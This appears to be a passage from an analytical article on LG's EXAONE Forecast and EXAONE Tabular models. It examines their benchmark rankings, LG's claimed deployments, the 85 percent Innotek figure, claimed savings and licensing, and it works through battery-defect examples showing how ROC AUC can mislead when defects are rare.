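The way developers run a model can affect its score as much as the choice of model. Sikder and Pillutla ran four open forecasters on 70 configurations, first with the history length in GIFT-Eval's reference code and then with only the last 512 steps. With the shorter history, errors rose by about 15 percent for TimesFM-2.5 and the original Toto and by 6 percent for Moirai 2.0. The change for Chronos-Bolt, an earlier Chronos model, was too small to distinguish from chance. By comparison, the best and worst of the top ten differed by 12 percent on the same configurations. GIFT-Eval does not record how much history each model received, so outsiders cannot compare LG's entries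 with their rivals on this either.

Other benchmarks could in principle distinguish closely ranked models more reliably. BOOM, which Datadog built from monitoring data, has 2,554 series. If each series counts as independent evidence, that is enough to distinguish every pair of neighbours in BOOM's top ten. But BOOM covers a much narrower field than GIFT-Eval, and LG's announcement included no results for EXAONE Forecast on BOOM or any other forecasting benchmark besides GIFT-Eval.

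## What are the two models used for?

LG says companies in its group already use both models. EXAONE Forecast predicts demand, raw-material prices and share prices, and EXAONE Tabular helps a factory adjust when its production process changes. LG also often mentions uses in health care and lending, but these are still plans. It has published few results from this work, and none of them compares either model's accuracy with that of the method it replaced.

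| Use | Model | Status according to LG |
|---|---|---|
| Product demand at LG Electronics | Forecast | in use |
| Raw-material prices at LG Energy Solution | Forecast | in use |
| Korean and US stocks | Forecast, as part of EXAONE BI | in use |
| Changing production processes at LG Innotek | Tabular | in use |
| Battery-cell defects | Tabular | under consideration in August, "already deployed" in September |
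| Disease risk, loan defaults, suspicious transactions | Tabular | trials planned for the second half of 2026 |
| Intensive-care patients, drug production | Tabular | suggested in September |

### Forecasts of demand, prices and stocks

LG said in its August announcement that LG Electronics and the battery maker LG Energy Solution use EXAONE Forecast, but it gave no forecast errors for either company. Judging the benefit would require comparing those errors with the errors from the companies' earlier forecasts, or from simply repeating last year's figures.

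More is public about the stock-market service, EXAONE BI (Business Intelligence), in which several AI agents analyse data, make forecasts and write explanations. 황 reports that it uses EXAONE Forecast and that South Korea's National Pension Service is a client. EXAONE BI's main product scores about 8,000 Korean and US stocks every day on how their prices are likely to move over the next four weeks. LG first offered the service for US stocks with the London Stock Exchange Group. In July 2026 it signed an agreement with Koscom, which runs much of the technology behind Korea's capital markets, to cover Korean stocks.

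In LG AI Research's announcement of the agreement, the two partners promise to keep checking the evidence behind the scores and the quality of the written explanations, but they give no record of past scores. An investor would want to know whether the stocks with the highest scores later outperformed those with the lowest, after trading costs. EXAONE Forecast's first place on GIFT-Eval doesn't show this, since the benchmark gives little weight to financial series. EXAONE BI also draws on about 20,000 news items, company filings and financial figures for each company, so even a good record would not be due to the forecasting model alone.

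### Battery cells and the planned trials

LG's statements about battery cells changed within five weeks. On 7 August, according to 이, LG was considering using EXAONE Tabular to predict defects from battery-cell inspection data, as part of trials planned for the rest of the year. On 9 September, Eo wrote that the model was "already deployed in critical manufacturing processes such as battery cell defect detection". Eo does not give the factory's name, a start date or a result. LG may have moved from planning to production in that time, or Eo may be counting a trial as a deployment.

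The other trials were to cover disease risk, using clinical data, and late payments and defaults on loans. The Investor reports that they would also cover detecting suspicious transactions. In September, Hwayoung Lee, LG AI Research's head of business development, suggested that hospitals could also use the models to predict how an intensive-care patient's condition will change, and that drug makers could use them to predict quality and energy use during production. LG does not appear to have published results from any of the trials by early December 2026.

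LG said in September that by the end of the year EXAONE Tabular would be able to predict several columns at once and reason in steps. For 2027, it planned a larger version that also accepts text.

### What the 85 percent measures

LG presented its business results on 14 September 2026 at the LG AI Talk Concert in Seoul. In the best-known result, LG Innotek, a group company that makes camera modules and semiconductor substrates, had cut the time it needs to respond to a production process change by about 85 percent.

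According to 김 (2026), in *LG, 제조·금융·과학에 '엑사원' 투입…전문가 AI 사업화 속도*, Yu Jeong-seon, the LG Innotek executive in charge of AI, said that retraining the company's earlier models took at least 14 days of production data, while EXAONE Tabular needed at most 50 hours of data. Fourteen days are 336 hours, and 50 hours is 85 percent less, so the 85 percent figure seems to measure how long the factory has to collect data before it can make predictions again.

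The 85 percent figure does not measure accuracy, the number of defects or computing time, and some coverage did not make this clear. The headline of 서 (2026), *LG이노텍, 엑사원으로 공정변화 예측 85% 빨라졌다*, says that predictions of process changes became 85 percent faster. Nam wrote about the time needed "to respond to model changes" in manufacturing generally and did not name LG Innotek.

The most important missing comparison is with the earlier models trained on the same 50 hours of data. Gradient-boosted trees can also train on that much data, and they take minutes or hours to do so, not days. LG Innotek presumably waited two weeks because predictions made sooner were too poor. If so, the time saved is real, but another foundation model such as TabPFN-3 might save as much. Yu said the new predictions were good enough to persuade customers, but gave no error rates and did not say how many production lines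 or process changes the figure covers.

It is also unclear whether LG Innotek uses the same model that competed on TabArena. 김 says Innotek's model has about 26 million parameters, but the released versions have about 21 million each. LG may have built a separate version for factories, or the 26 million figure may be a mistake.

At the same event, LG reported that EXAONE Tabular's predictions stayed stable in an internal test with 20 percent of the input data missing, but it did not give scores with and without the missing data. LG also said the model can use raw data without separate preparation. The released software accepts raw numbers, but users must first convert words into codes.

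### Savings of tens of billions of won

Two reports of the event differ on the second figure, the projects' financial effect. 황 quotes Hwayoung Lee as saying that "each project" was saving tens of billions of won. 김 (2026), in *LG AI연구원 "엑사원 외부 공급 계획…프런티어 모델 도전 병행"*, reports that only some projects had effects of that size, which could be either lower costs or higher profits.

The narrower version is more plausible. LG AI Research counts more than 100 projects with group companies over about five years. If each had saved even 10 billion won, the total would exceed 1 trillion won, and LG would probably have announced that figure instead. "Each project" may refer only to Hwang's examples: running large chemical plants automatically, inspecting parts and finished products, and forecasting demand and raw-material prices.

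In either version, the savings are weak evidence of the value of EXAONE Tabular or EXAONE Forecast. Most of the five years had passed before LG announced the two models, so earlier systems must have produced much of the savings. LG did not say whether the amounts are annual or totals, what the projects cost, or how it estimated what the companies would have spent without AI.

### How LG supplies the models

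LG wants to sell EXAONE Tabular outside the group. In Korea, it mainly plans to install the model on customers' own computers, working with partners such as LG CNS, the group's IT services company. The model is small enough to run on a modest graphics processor and needs no connection to outside networks, which suits factories that keep their process data secret. Abroad, LG plans to offer the model through a cloud interface, and in September it was still in talks with cloud companies about this.

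The choice matters more for an in-context model than for boosted trees. A firm can train trees on its own computers and put only the finished model in the cloud. EXAONE Tabular needs the labelled rows for every prediction, so a firm that uses the cloud interface has to upload at least some of its inspection records.

Lee was asked whether LG would supply the model to Samsung Electronics, a competitor, and said it would if Samsung wanted it. His answer did not mean the two companies were negotiating. Lee also described outside demand as very strong, but LG gave no sales target.

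### Two licences and a download count

Anyone can download EXAONE Tabular. LG AI Research's licence for the code that runs the model permits commercial use, but its licence for the weights (the trained parameters) permits only non-commercial research and education.

The code can't predict anything without weights. A firm could legally build the code into a product, but it would have to train its own weights, and LG has not released the generator that produced its training tables. In practice, a factory using EXAONE Tabular in production needs the separate commercial licence that Eo mentions. It should also ask LG whether an internal trial counts as research.

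On 25 November 2026, the model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, showed 153,561 downloads for the previous month. That is a lot for a specialised model, but one team can account for many downloads, because LG's software fetches the weights automatically whenever the team sets up a new machine. The count is also poor evidence of commercial use, given the licence.

### A good ranking score with many false alarms

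A firm considering the model because of its TabArena rank would first have to test it on the firm's own data, against its current method and well-tuned boosted trees. If the process changes over time, the test rows should come from a later period than the labelled ones. The firm could also pick a past change in the process, give every method the first 50 hours of data after it, and compare their predictions for the following week. LG Innotek's figure doesn't include such a comparison.

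The firm also has to consider the cost of false alarms, which a ranking score doesn't measure. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 battery cells, of which 100 are defective and 99,900 are sound. A hypothetical model, X, sorts them into three levels of risk.

| Risk according to model X | Defective | Sound | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| Medium | 9 | 8,991 | 0.1% |
| Low | 1 | 89,910 | 0.001% |

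ROC AUC, TabArena's measure for binary tasks, compares every defective cell with every sound one, and ties count as half. A defective cell in the high group outranks 99 percent of the sound cells and ties with 1 percent, which gives 0.995. The corresponding figures for the medium and low groups are 0.945 and 0.45. Weighted by the number of defective cells in each group, the ROC AUC is

0.90 × 0.995 + 0.09 × 0.945 + 0.01 × 0.45 = 0.985

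This is close to the maximum of 1. But if the factory checks every cell in the high group, 999 of its 1,089 alarms are false, or about 11 for every defect found. Checking the medium group as well finds nine more defects but adds 8,991 false alarms.

This happens because defective cells are rare. The model wrongly puts only 1 percent of sound cells in the high group, but there are 999 sound cells for every defective one. If 1 cell in 10 were defective and the model sorted cells equally well, 91 percent of the alarms would be real, and the ROC AUC would still be 0.985.

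Using the most likely class doesn't help either. No group has a risk above 50 percent, so if each cell's predicted risk is its group's average, calling *predict* in LG's software would label all 100,000 cells sound. Those labels would be 99.9 percent accurate but miss every defect. The factory has to request the probabilities and set its own threshold.

That threshold depends on costs. If a missed defect costs 100,000 won and checking a cell costs 5,000 won because the check destroys it, a check pays off only when the risk is above 5,000/100,000, or 5 percent. The factory would then check only the high group. If a quick second measurement costing 50 won is enough, the threshold falls to 0.05 percent, and the medium group is worth checking too. In both cases the probabilities have to be accurate, and ROC AUC does not measure that.

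Costs can even reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model Y puts 80 defective and 80 sound cells in its high group and ranks the others no better than chance. Its ROC AUC is only 0.90, but half of the cells it flags are defective. The table shows what the factory saves on 100,000 cells after paying for the checks, if each check reliably identifies a defect.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
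| ROC AUC | 0.985 | 0.900 |
| Saving if a check costs 5,000 won | 3.6 million won | 7.2 million won |
| Saving if a check costs 50 won | 9.4 million won | 8.0 million won |

With expensive checks, the model that would lose on TabArena saves twice as much.

Rare defects also make testing slow. If 1 cell in 1,000 is defective, a line that produces 200 cells an hour takes 50 hours to produce about ten defective ones. If a model catches nine of those ten, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55 percent to almost 100 percent. Rare defects also make EXAONE Tabular's automatic choice of columns in wide tables less reliable, because it bases that choice on random samples of at most 512 rows. At the same defect rate, about 60 percent of 512-row samples contain no defective cell.

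Computing time depends on whether the factory requests predictions one at a time or in batches. The model's speed on TabArena suggests that computing time will rarely be a problem for large batches. But the default software does not store its work on the labelled rows, so it would repeat that work for every cell if the factory requested each prediction separately. If the factory waits for 1,000 new cells, the software does that work once for the whole batch, but a defective cell may have moved down the production line by the time its prediction arrives.
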